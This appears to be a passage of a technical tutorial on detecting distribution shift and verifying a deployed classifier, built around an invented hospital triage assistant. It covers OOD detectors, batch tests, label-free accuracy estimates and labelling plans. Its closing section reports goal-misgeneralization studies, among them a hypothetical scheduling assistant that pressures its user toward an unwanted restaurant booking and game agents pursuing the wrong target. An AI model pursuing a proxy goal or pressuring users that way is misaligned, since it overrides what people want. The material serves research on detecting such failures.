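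Training the classifier on unfamiliar examples has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly put bottles and cans in "anything else", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to give low-confidence answers on a broad set of outside images improved detection on most collections, but the network lost more than 10% of its accuracy on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A hospital would usually prefer a system that stays accurate despite such changes to one that flags them.

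### The case for using detectors anyway

A defender of OOD detection can grant that no detector will catch every conceivable change, but argue that real changes are often easier to detect than the cats and dogs, and that modern networks have learned from far more than the classes they sort. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier. On three collections that people had checked for mislabelled familiar images, the best detector for each reached an AUROC of 96.2% to 97.4% and missed 12% to 19% of the unfamiliar images. Those results are good, but the best detector for each collection was chosen with hindsight.

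The same paper also has the strongest evidence against trusting a detector too readily. Its new test uses 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that someone had labelled an electric ray. The best detector for EVA02-L missed 65% of them. The best AUROC was 84.2%, slightly higher than on an older collection where the best detector missed only 48%, so a respectable AUROC can accompany a very high miss rate.

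Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried models that learn from images paired with text. These can compare a photograph with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and flag the photograph if the other names fit better. Given the 522 correct names for the unfamiliar objects, the best model missed only 6.0%. With names a language model suggested as near neighbours of the known classes, it missed 51.3%. The first result answers the dog experiment, because a broadly trained model does have features that separate such images. But the detector works that well only if somebody already knows what the new objects will be.

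Theoretical results are similar. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no detection method works in general if the learner sees only familiar examples, however many it sees. This holds even if no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. Detection becomes learnable if a gap of some minimum size separates the two groups, or if the groups don't overlap and the probability density of one of them changes smoothly. Even then, there may be no single number of examples that is enough for every case, unless the familiar data also stay within a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data often have these properties. But an examiner can't check for a gap before the inputs have changed, and in the dog experiment there was clearly no gap in the features.

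A common way to detect text unfamiliar to a language model is to average the numbers that represent each word or part of a word, then compute the Mahalanobis distance between that average and those of familiar texts. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that averaging can erase what is unusual about a text. For example, a familiar text with two words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as an unfamiliar one with words at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their detector instead learns which words to give weight to. With a model that summarises news from the XSUM collection, averaging missed 92% of articles from another news source, while the new detector missed 13%. Across four kinds of unfamiliar text, the new detector's miss rate was 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. The improvement was much smaller on English-to-French translation, where the miss rate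 fell from 77.08% to 70.37%.

Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector caught 95% of the offensive texts in one collection while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts, whereas the best rival flagged 75.2% of them. But the safe prompts were instructions to an assistant and the offensive texts were social-media posts, so some of the separation may come from the type of text rather than its harmfulness.

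### When shifted inputs are rare

Even a detector with a good catch rate produces mostly false alarms if shifted inputs are rare. In an invented case, 1% of 10,000 inputs are shifted. The detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the ordinary ones:

Real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 9,900 × 0.20 = 1,980

Share of alarms that are real: 95 / (95 + 1,980) = 4.6%

Fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, as in the best result of Ganguly and colleagues, there would be 198 false alarms and about a third of all alarms would be real. Only 5 of the 7,925 unflagged inputs are shifted, so an unflagged input is very probably ordinary, but any input already had a 99% chance of being ordinary before the detector ran.

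Counting alarms doesn't help much here either. If no inputs had shifted, the examiner would expect 2,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 40. The total of 2,075 is less than two standard deviations above that.

### Comparing batches

The mix of inputs can change even when each input looks ordinary. Suppose one patient in five came by ambulance during the training period. If that share doubles, a detector that looks at one record at a time has little to flag, because an ambulance arrival is still ordinary. The examiner has to compare a batch of new records with a batch of old ones using a two-sample test, which measures how surprising the difference would be if both batches came from the same distribution.

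For a category such as mode of arrival, the examiner can compare counts with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Of 100 new arrivals at the invented hospital, we would expect 20 by ambulance and 80 on foot under the old pattern. If 40 come by ambulance and 60 on foot, the chi-squared statistic is 400/20 + 400/80 = 25. If the pattern hadn't changed, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 100 patients are more than enough to detect a doubling in the share arriving by ambulance. For a numeric input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for a change by measuring the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions.

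Testing one column at a time can miss a change in how the columns relate to each other. The hospital might have as many ambulance arrivals and minor complaints as before, but with the minor complaints now coming by ambulance. A classifier two-sample test can find this. The examiner mixes old and new records, trains a classifier to tell which batch each came from, and tests it on records held out from training. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between the batches. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) use the classifier's AUROC to measure the change, and look at which features it relied on to see what changed.

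Batch tests also catch changes that don't matter. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which only one of two features determines the right answer. A well-trained model ignores the other, so a change in that feature alters the inputs but not the output. They suggest comparing how much each feature contributes to the outputs before and after the change, since an unused feature contributes nothing in either period. At the hospital, a new form that makes every intake note longer would set off a test on the notes, but the change would be harmless if probes had already shown that length makes no difference to the assistant.

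An outside examiner who has only the system's outputs can test whether those have changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that pick an answer from a fixed list, such as the topic of a news article. When the researchers changed how common each topic was, accuracy stayed largely intact, and detectors based on confidence or on distance from familiar inputs detected the change in at most 1% of trials. A chi-squared test on the models' answers, taken 50 at a time, detected it in 95% of trials with one model and 99% with another, after about 36 items. In trials without any change, the test raised false alarms 6% and 10% of the time, above the 5% target. The rise in sepsis alerts early in the pandemic was this kind of change in outputs. An update to the system can also cause one, so the examiner should first rerun old records to rule that out.

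### Two changes at the invented hospital

Here are two examples of what could happen after the training period. To keep the arithmetic simple, the assistant in both examples follows only the rule "ambulance means urgent", and x contains only the mode of arrival.

In one invented case, the share of ambulance arrivals doubles to 40%, perhaps because a nearby emergency department has closed. Urgent cases still make up 80% of ambulance patients and 10% of walk-ins:

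0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.32 + 0.54 = 0.86

In the other, the ambulance share stays at 20%, but only 30% of ambulance patients are now urgent, perhaps because a new service brings in people with minor complaints:

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.06 + 0.72 = 0.78

| Invented figures, per 10,000 arrivals | Training period | Ambulance share doubles | Ambulance patients less often urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
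| Ambulance arrivals | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Batch test on mode of arrival | – | Loud alarm | No alarm |
| Rule is right | 8,800 | 8,600 | 7,800 |
| "Everyone can wait" is right | 7,600 | 6,200 | 8,600 |

The change that sets off the loud alarm lowers the rule's accuracy by 2 points. The rule is as sound as before, and it now misses about 16% of urgent patients (600 of 3,800), down from a third. When ambulance patients are less often urgent, the rule loses 10 points of accuracy and no alarm goes off. It is then less accurate than telling everybody to wait, and 1,400 of the 2,000 patients it marks "urgent" are not.

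If x included the whole intake note, a classifier two-sample test might detect the silent change, because more ambulance notes would mention sprained ankles and fewer would mention chest pain. This would work only if the notes recorded what makes a case urgent.

### What an alarm is worth

An alarm is a good reason to collect labels and a hint about where to collect them, but it doesn't show that the heuristic is outdated or which answers are wrong. Saeed and colleagues tried to predict their models' errors using only each input's distance from familiar inputs, and did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. The models found some unfamiliar inputs easy and gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled familiar ones.

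The examiner should look at what set off the alarm before deciding how much effort to spend on it. If the cue itself has changed, such as when there are twice as many ambulances, the examiner should check the labels promptly, even though the change may turn out to be harmless. The examiner can leave changes in anything the probes found irrelevant until later.

If the test raises no alarm, that shows only that it found no change of the kind and size it could detect. With 100 arrivals, a rise in the ambulance share from 20% to 25% is only 1.25 standard deviations and would probably go unnoticed, while with 10,000 arrivals it would be unmistakable. The old batch also has to come from before the suspected change, or the test will compare the new conditions with themselves. No amount of input data can reveal a pure relation shift, so the invented hospital needs doctors to label a random sample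 of ambulance patients and walk-ins at regular intervals, including in months when no detector raises an alarm.

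## Checking whether the rule still gives right answers

Labels for new cases would show whether the triage assistant's rule still works, but a doctor has to review each case to label it. In other fields the right answer may not exist yet. A bank, for example, may only learn months later that a borrower can't repay. Researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate a system's accuracy on new cases using only labels from old ones. These methods can work well when the inputs have changed, but a short proof shows that none of them can detect a pure relation shift. To detect one, the examiner has to collect new labels, though sometimes a handful is enough.

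### Estimates from confidence

A crude estimate of accuracy is the system's average confidence. If it gives its answers an average probability of 80%, perhaps 80% of them are right. But networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence instead, which works as follows:

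1. Run the system on old labelled cases that it did not train on, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of these cases with confidence below t equals the share the system got wrong.
3. Run the system on new, unlabelled cases. The share with confidence below t is the estimated error rate.

If the system got 12% of the old cases wrong, the threshold is set so that 12% of the old cases fall below it. If 20% of the new cases then fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 80%. The cases below the threshold don't have to be the ones the system gets wrong, as long as the totals match.

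For natural changes to the ImageNet photographs, such as a newly collected set, Garg and colleagues' estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for estimates based on average confidence. The errors were much larger when the new pictures showed kinds of things missing from the training data, even though they belonged to the same classes. On a collection of animal pictures, the average error was 4.2 points for familiar kinds and 11.4 for new ones. On a collection of pictures of inanimate objects, the average errors were 10.3 and 18.3 points, respectively.

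Garg and colleagues also analysed a small mathematical model that resembles an outdated heuristic. Its classifier uses a reliable feature, which fully determines the right answer, and a cue that only tends to agree with that feature. When the cue agrees less often than before, accuracy falls, and the method still estimates the new accuracy correctly. This result holds only if the classifier gives some weight to the reliable feature, so it would not cover an assistant that looked only at how patients arrive. The reliable feature must also keep the same range of values. If that range narrows, the method overestimates accuracy.

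### Estimates from agreement

When two models give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Another way to estimate the error rate on new cases is therefore to train two models separately on the same data and measure how often they disagree on those cases. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by 4.8 percentage points on newly collected photographs in the classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and by 24.4 points on digits from unfamiliar collections.

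Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a better way to use agreement. They took a large number of networks and measured how often each pair agreed on old data and on new data. When they plotted one against the other, the pairs often fell close to a straight line. In those cases the networks' accuracies on old and new data also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An examiner can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no new labels, and then use it to convert old accuracy into new accuracy:

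Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Here a and b are the slope and intercept of the agreement line. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches percentages near 0 and 100 so that the points fall on a straighter line. For photographs with artificial fog, a was 0.870 and b was −0.239. With these values, a network with 88% accuracy on clear photographs has an estimated accuracy of 78% in fog. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 77%.

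The average error was at most 2 points on the datasets where the line held. On images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so the examiner at least gets a warning that the estimate is unreliable. Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks, not for older kinds of model such as random forests.

Agreement between models is a poor guide to accuracy when they share a heuristic. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) explains that if models rely on the same misleading cue, their errors are no longer independent and they agree more. Ten triage models that had all learned "ambulance means urgent" would agree about almost every patient, even if arriving by ambulance no longer indicated urgency.

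Copies of one large pre-trained model are especially likely to share their errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested several ways of making such copies differ. Only starting each copy with a different random final layer reliably produced matching lines. On artificially corrupted photographs, this method's estimates were off by about 15% of the true accuracy on average, compared with 37% when the copies differed only in the order of their training examples. An outside examiner usually can't retrain the vendor's model and could train substitutes instead, but these might not learn the vendor's rule.

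### Monitoring disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M that detects a fall in accuracy without estimating its size. It relies on disagreement among slightly different models that all fit the same training data. These models mostly agree on familiar cases, and if they start to disagree on new ones, there is less reason to trust any of them.

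The developer first trains the network so that its final layer gives a range of plausible scores for each answer. To calibrate the monitor, the developer takes a batch of m old cases, draws K sets of answers from that range, and compares each set with the system's usual answers. The monitor keeps the largest rate of disagreement:

φ = max over k of (number of cases where set k differs from the usual answers) / m

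Repeating this on many old batches shows how large φ normally gets. Once in use, the monitor computes φ the same way for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of the old values. At that stage it needs neither new labels nor the training data.

On tissue images from a new hospital, where the model was known to perform worse, D3M raised an alarm in 89% of trials with 10 images and 99% with 50. On heart disease records from different hospitals, the rate was 38% with 10 patients and 69% with 50, and results varied widely between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older ones, performance fell and D3M detected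 the change.

The proof that disagreement tracks accuracy assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. Even when only the inputs shift, the monitor can fail if the original model was poorly trained. The plausible alternatives may then disagree so much on old cases that a real decline sets off the alarm hardly more often than chance would. The developer also has to build D3M into the system, so an outside examiner can't simply add it later.

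### Reproducing the change on old cases

Another approach is to reweight the old labelled cases so that their mix matches the new cases, then score the system on them. If the share of ambulance arrivals rises from 20% to 40%, the examiner can count each old ambulance patient as 2 patients and each old walk-in as 0.75. For the invented hospital, this gives an accuracy of 86%, which is correct if arriving by ambulance still indicates the same thing about a patient as it did before.

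But the same change in the records can have a different cause. In another invented case, the hospital's new software records half of all ambulance patients as walk-ins. Ambulance arrivals seem to have fallen from 20% to 10%, so reweighting gives

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.89

In fact the same patients are coming as before. Among 10,000 arrivals, the assistant is right about 800 of the 1,000 ambulance patients who are still recorded correctly, 200 of the 1,000 who are now recorded as walk-ins, and 7,200 of the 8,000 real walk-ins:

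(800 + 200 + 7,200) / 10,000 = 0.82

An examiner could have found the 82% by deliberately introducing the same mistake into the old records and running the assistant on them. Repairing the software would fix the problem, because the rule is no worse than before.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. The examiner uses logs from the data pipeline to find which fields have become faulty and how, then introduces the same faults into the old labelled records, for instance by deleting as many ages as are missing from the new ones. Next, the examiner reweights the old records to match the new population, using only fields that the faults have not affected. Finally, the examiner runs the system on the altered records and scores its answers against the old labels.

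One test used a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. It measured how well each method estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Reweighting was off by 0.01 when customers had really become less active. When a simulated fault had set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero, it was off by 0.16, worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

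In further tests on this service, with missing data and a changing population, reproducing both changes gave an average error of 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.112 for assuming no change. But for a model of loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score than this method did.

Leest and colleagues simulated the faults and assumed in most tests that the examiner had identified all of them, which is optimistic. In a twelve-week demonstration, their estimate also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The drop was in the data before they added any faults, and they could not establish its cause. Their method assumes that similar customers are as likely to cancel as before. If that likelihood had changed, reweighting old customers could not have reproduced the change.

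### Why a pure relation shift is invisible without labels

Hospitals A and B are two versions of the invented hospital. In A, nothing has changed, and the assistant's rule is right in 88% of cases. B has the same assistant and mix of inputs, but ambulance patients are now less often urgent, so the rule is right in only 78%. As before, the input contains only the mode of arrival. Let T be any accuracy estimate or alarm that uses no new labels.

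1. The new inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals.
2. The assistant is the same, so its answers and its confidence in them also have the same distribution.
3. The old labelled data come from before the change, so they are the same too.
4. T is computed only from these things, perhaps with the help of random numbers or extra models trained on them. Therefore T has the same distribution in both hospitals.

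An alarm with a 5% chance of going off in hospital A has the same chance in hospital B. A method for estimating accuracy is also equally likely to give any particular estimate in either hospital, even though the rule's true accuracy is 88% in A and 78% in B. An estimate less than 5 points from 88% is above 83%, so it is more than 5 points too high for hospital B. If a method is off by less than 5 points more than half the time in hospital A, it must therefore be off by more than 5 points more than half the time in hospital B.

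In this silent triage case, the same share of patients falls below the confidence threshold as before, so the estimated accuracy is still 88%. Separately trained models agree as often as before, which also gives an estimate of 88%. D3M is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was on the old data. Leest and colleagues' method finds no faults to reproduce and no population change to correct for, so it also gives 88%.

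Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without some restriction on the classifier, old labelled data and new inputs determine its accuracy on new data only if they also determine the new relation between inputs and right answers. The examiner therefore has to assume what kind of change has occurred, and different assumptions can give different accuracies for the same data.

Suppose the share of ambulance arrivals at the invented hospital rises to 40%. If patients who come by ambulance are as likely to be urgent as before, and so are those who don't, the rule is right 86% of the time. But the share may have risen because more patients are urgent, with urgent and non-urgent patients each as likely to call an ambulance as before. In that case, about 57% of all patients must be urgent, and the rule is right only 79% of the time. The arrival records look the same in both cases.

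Label-free estimates have worked well on photographs, which suggests that real changes usually leave some trace in the inputs. A learned heuristic is harder to check this way because it often depends on a cue whose connection with the right answer was never guaranteed, and that connection can change without affecting the recorded inputs. Recording more about each patient might reveal the change, but the examiner can't count on having recorded the right thing.

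### How many labels are enough

The simplest plan is to draw patients at random, have doctors label them, and count how often the assistant was right. Suppose the examiner wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 88%, and an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 78%. The usual normal approximation gives the number of labels:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.88 × 0.12) + 0.842 × √(0.78 × 0.22)) / (0.88 − 0.78)]² ≈ 78

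The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

An examiner who already knows the rule can do much better. The probes showed that the assistant relies mainly on the mode of arrival, so the examiner can label only the ambulance patients it marked "urgent" and check whether they were. The share who really are urgent was 80% in the training period and is 30% in the silent case. Seven labels are enough to tell these apart if the examiner declares failure when three or fewer of the seven patients are urgent:

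Chance of a false alarm if 80% are urgent: 3.3%

Chance of detecting the failure if 30% are urgent: 87%

The difference is so large because the change affects only ambulance patients. A random sample of 78 would include only about 16 of them, and the other 62 labels would go to walk-ins.

The seven labels do not give the assistant's overall accuracy, and they can't reveal a change among walk-ins. If an ambulance strike raised the share of urgent walk-ins from 10% to 25%, the examiner would need about 33 labels from walk-ins to detect it with the same approximation. To estimate overall accuracy, the examiner has to sample both groups and weight the results by their size:

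accuracy = 0.20 × (share right among ambulance patients) + 0.80 × (share right among walk-ins)

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar principle to choose between versions of an image classifier. A label can help to choose between two versions only if they give different answers, so the method requests labels for those cases. It stops when the remaining labels could no longer change the choice, or when the possible gain in accuracy isn't worth another label. On one set of corrupted photographs it used about 612 labels, while another selection method used 7,065 and reached almost the same accuracy. For the triage assistant, the rules "ambulance means urgent" and "everyone can wait" differ only on ambulance patients, so only those patients' labels help to decide which rule is better.

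The labelled patients still have to be a fair sample of the group. Zhang and colleagues show that adding more biased labels can make a wrong choice more certain. If Δ is the true advantage of the better rule and b is the bias in the sample, extra labels tend to strengthen the wrong conclusion when Δ + b is negative. In the silent case, "can wait" is right for 70% of ambulance patients and "urgent" for 30%, so Δ is 40 points. If the examiner labels only patients who arrive at night, and 65% of those are urgent, the old rule of "urgent" appears to be ahead by 30 points. That makes b −70 points, and labelling more night-time patients will never correct the error.

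### Checking more than once

The seven-label test has a 3.3% chance of a false alarm each time. If the hospital repeats it every month with new patients and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹² ≈ 33%

False alarms become more likely if the examiner checks the results after every label and stops as soon as they look bad. A sequential test limits the total chance of a false alarm, however often the examiner checks.

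Here is one such test for the ambulance patients. The examiner starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each label by the probability of that label if the rule has failed, divided by its probability if the rule still works:

Patient was urgent: multiply by 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

Patient was not urgent: multiply by 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5

If the score ever reaches 20, the examiner declares that the rule has failed. If only the second of the first five patients is urgent, the score goes to 3.5, 1.3, 4.6, 16.1 and 56.3, and the examiner stops after the fifth.

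The test works because the score is like a gambler's money in a fair game as long as 80% of the patients are urgent. The average multiplier is then exactly 1:

0.80 × 0.375 + 0.20 × 3.5 = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1

A gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game without borrowing has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the examiner checks after every patient for years. If, from the start, only 30% of ambulance patients are urgent, the test needs about six labels on average.

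The test is slow to detect a failure if the rule has worked for a while first. After 20 patients of whom 16 were urgent, the score is about 0.00002, and climbing from there to 20 would take more than 20 further labels on average. The usual solution, called a CUSUM, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The examiner then loses the lifetime guarantee, because a test that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. But with a threshold of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 labels on average, and the test still detects the fall to 30% after about a dozen labels.

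### Where the accuracy went

Once new labels have confirmed that accuracy has fallen, the examiner can ask how much of the fall is due to a relation shift. Cai and colleagues call their method for this DISDE. Let p be the old distribution of inputs and q the new one. For each input x, let R_p(x) be the system's error rate under the old relation and R_q(x) its error rate under the new one. The two can only be compared on inputs that occur in both periods, so the method defines a shared distribution s, which is high where p and q are both high:

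s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Writing E_s for the average over this shared distribution, and E_p and E_q for the averages over the old and new inputs, the rise in the error rate splits into three parts:

Harder familiar cases: E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]

Relation shift: E_s[R_q] − E_s[R_p]

Cases that used to be rare or absent: E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q]

The examiner can get the weights without knowing p and q by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. This works because the records it classifies with low confidence are typical of both periods.

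In one of the two changes at the invented hospital, the ambulance share doubles, and ambulance patients then make up 28% of the shared distribution.

| Invented figures, in percentage points | Ambulance share doubles | Ambulance patients less often urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | 0.8 | 0 |
| Relation shift | 0 | 10 |
| Cases that used to be rare or absent | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total loss of accuracy | 2 | 10 |

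Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two kinds of input shift can be somewhat arbitrary. It is arbitrary here because ambulance patients were common in both periods. The division between input shift and relation shift is more useful. In their employment example, the method attributed a substantial part of the drop in performance from West Virginia to Maryland to a relation shift. They had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

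An average can also hide a large drop in performance for one group of people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT for finding such groups. The examiner first decides how small a group and how small a drop would still matter. The method then uses part of the labelled data to find a group for which performance seems to have dropped, and tests that group on the rest. Without that separation, a search through many possible groups would almost always find one that looked bad by chance. If the drop is confirmed, further tests check which variables could explain it.

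Singh and colleagues took a model trained at an academic hospital to predict readmissions and applied it to patients at a hospital that serves many poorer people. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. The tests pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this difference, the test no longer found a significant loss from input shift in any group. The fault arose when the model moved between hospitals, but a software update at a single hospital could later cause the same fault.

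Finding an unknown group takes far more labels than testing a known cue. In one simulation with 8,000 labelled records from each setting, SHIFT detected a relation shift confined to one group in only 56% of trials, compared with 26% and 6% for the two other methods tested. An examiner who has already identified the heuristic should therefore test the cases that depend on its cue before searching more widely.

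### Labels that the system has influenced

Finlayson and colleagues describe a deployed sepsis model that drifted during the pandemic, but counts of its alerts cannot show how much accuracy it lost. To measure the loss, reviewers would have had to randomly sample patients from before and after the pandemic began, both with and without alerts, and determine who had sepsis.

Medical records might mislead people checking a sepsis prediction model, because staff act on its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to test for sepsis, so doctors are more likely to find cases among flagged patients than among others, and the model looks better than it is. An alert can also prompt early treatment that stops an infection from becoming sepsis, so a useful warning is recorded as a false alarm.

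The triage assistant could influence its own labels in the same way. Suppose the invented hospital takes its labels from the urgency that the treating doctor records, and the doctor can see the assistant's mark. In the silent case the assistant is wrong about 22% of patients. If its mark sways the doctor in half of those cases, the measured accuracy is

0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89

That is higher than the 88% from before the change, and collecting thousands of such labels would only make the wrong figure more precise.

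Some labels never arrive. An urgent patient who is told to wait may give up and go home, and the hospital never learns of the mistake. Leest and colleagues mention that a bank may confirm a fraud only after someone investigates it. If the bank's model chooses which payments to investigate, many of the frauds it misses may never be counted as errors. Leest and colleagues also point out that changing how an outcome is defined can alter measured performance even if the model is working as before.

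The examiner should therefore choose patients at random within each group, including some whom the assistant told to wait, and follow up those who left. Doctors should judge each case without seeing the assistant's mark, relying as far as possible on information that staff recorded before acting on that mark. They should also apply the same definition of "urgent" to a sample of old cases, so that a change in the standard does not look like a change in the patients.

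## Checking whether the system can do what is now needed

Labels can show that the invented hospital's ambulance rule has stopped working, but not why the assistant still uses it. Before looking for a reason, the examiner has to find out whether the assistant can do anything else. Now that only 30% of ambulance patients are urgent, it needs to tell a heart attack from a sprained ankle when both patients arrive by ambulance. If it can't, it will make the same errors however much it learns about the change. An examiner who skipped this step could easily mistake those errors for signs of ignorance of the change or adherence to the old rule.

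### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system undergoes goal misgeneralization when it keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that schedules a woman's social life. Before the pandemic she met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned to book restaurants rather than to follow her preferences. When the pandemic comes, she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the assistant can arrange a video call.

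Shah and colleagues define the terms as follows:

- A system is capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording the prompt or training briefly on a little data.
- Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning.
- Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new conditions, the system is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

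The definition of capability is provisional. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply a desire or inner representation. The heuristic "ambulance means urgent" therefore qualifies, with "mark ambulance patients urgent" as the goal, as long as the assistant can judge urgency from clinical signs.

One of their experiments shows the difference between a wrong goal and a loss of ability. An agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had evidence of its mistake.

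Sometimes a system's ordinary behaviour already shows that it has the ability. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher asked what 6 was. After the user replied "6", it answered 8, so it could do the arithmetic.

### CoinRun and the keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places,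 the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this result to explain goal misgeneralization.

Agents missed the coin much less often if it was in a random place in just 2% of their training levels. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to collect it anywhere.

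In CoinRun, the agent could clearly still run and jump. Whether it could have gone for a coin in the middle of a level is less clear, because it never had to turn aside for one in training. Shah and colleagues found that the original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so seeing the coin made little difference. The agents trained on varied levels don't show whether the original agent had this ability, since their training may have taught them to look for coins.

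Definitions of the fault differ on whether the system must be capable of the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent earns little reward while competently pursuing something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also defines the fault by competence at another goal. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended goal, and an examiner needs this stricter version. To apply it to CoinRun, a researcher could count how few varied levels the original agent needed before it collected the coin.

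The ability is much clearer in "keys and chests", Langosco and colleagues' name for the game in which an agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the ratio was reversed in the test. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. It had opened chests throughout training and still opened some in the test, so it could still do what was needed.

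### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also tried to separate a wrong goal from a breakdown mathematically, with a method from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. An "agent" acts so as to achieve some goal, while a "device" just follows a table that links each observation to an action. Let τ be the path the system took, R a possible goal and d a possible table:

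p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d)

Each sum averages over everything the system might be under that explanation. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

p(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

The researchers tested this on paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Any accessible square could be the goal, and a device could detect only the type of square in front of it. Some paths led straight to the square where the goal used to be. A goal easily explains such a path, whereas few tables would produce it, so the probability that an agent had produced it was 0.9999. Other paths imitated a breakdown by wandering at random until they met a memorised route, and for those the probability was 0.0674.

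Paths to the correct goal also scored 0.9999, so the method can't distinguish a right goal from a wrong one without also using the reward. The researchers generated all the paths to fit the categories, which made the test easy. They also warn that each goal's probability is hard to specify in advance, and that the calculation quickly becomes too large in complex environments.

The method doesn't help with the triage assistant, which makes a single decision about each patient. The assistant would make the same marks whether it pursued the goal of marking ambulance patients urgent or used a table that links ambulances to urgent. Even where the method works, it shows only that a system is competent at something. The examiner still has to test whether the system is competent at what the new conditions require.

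### Old goals in newer systems

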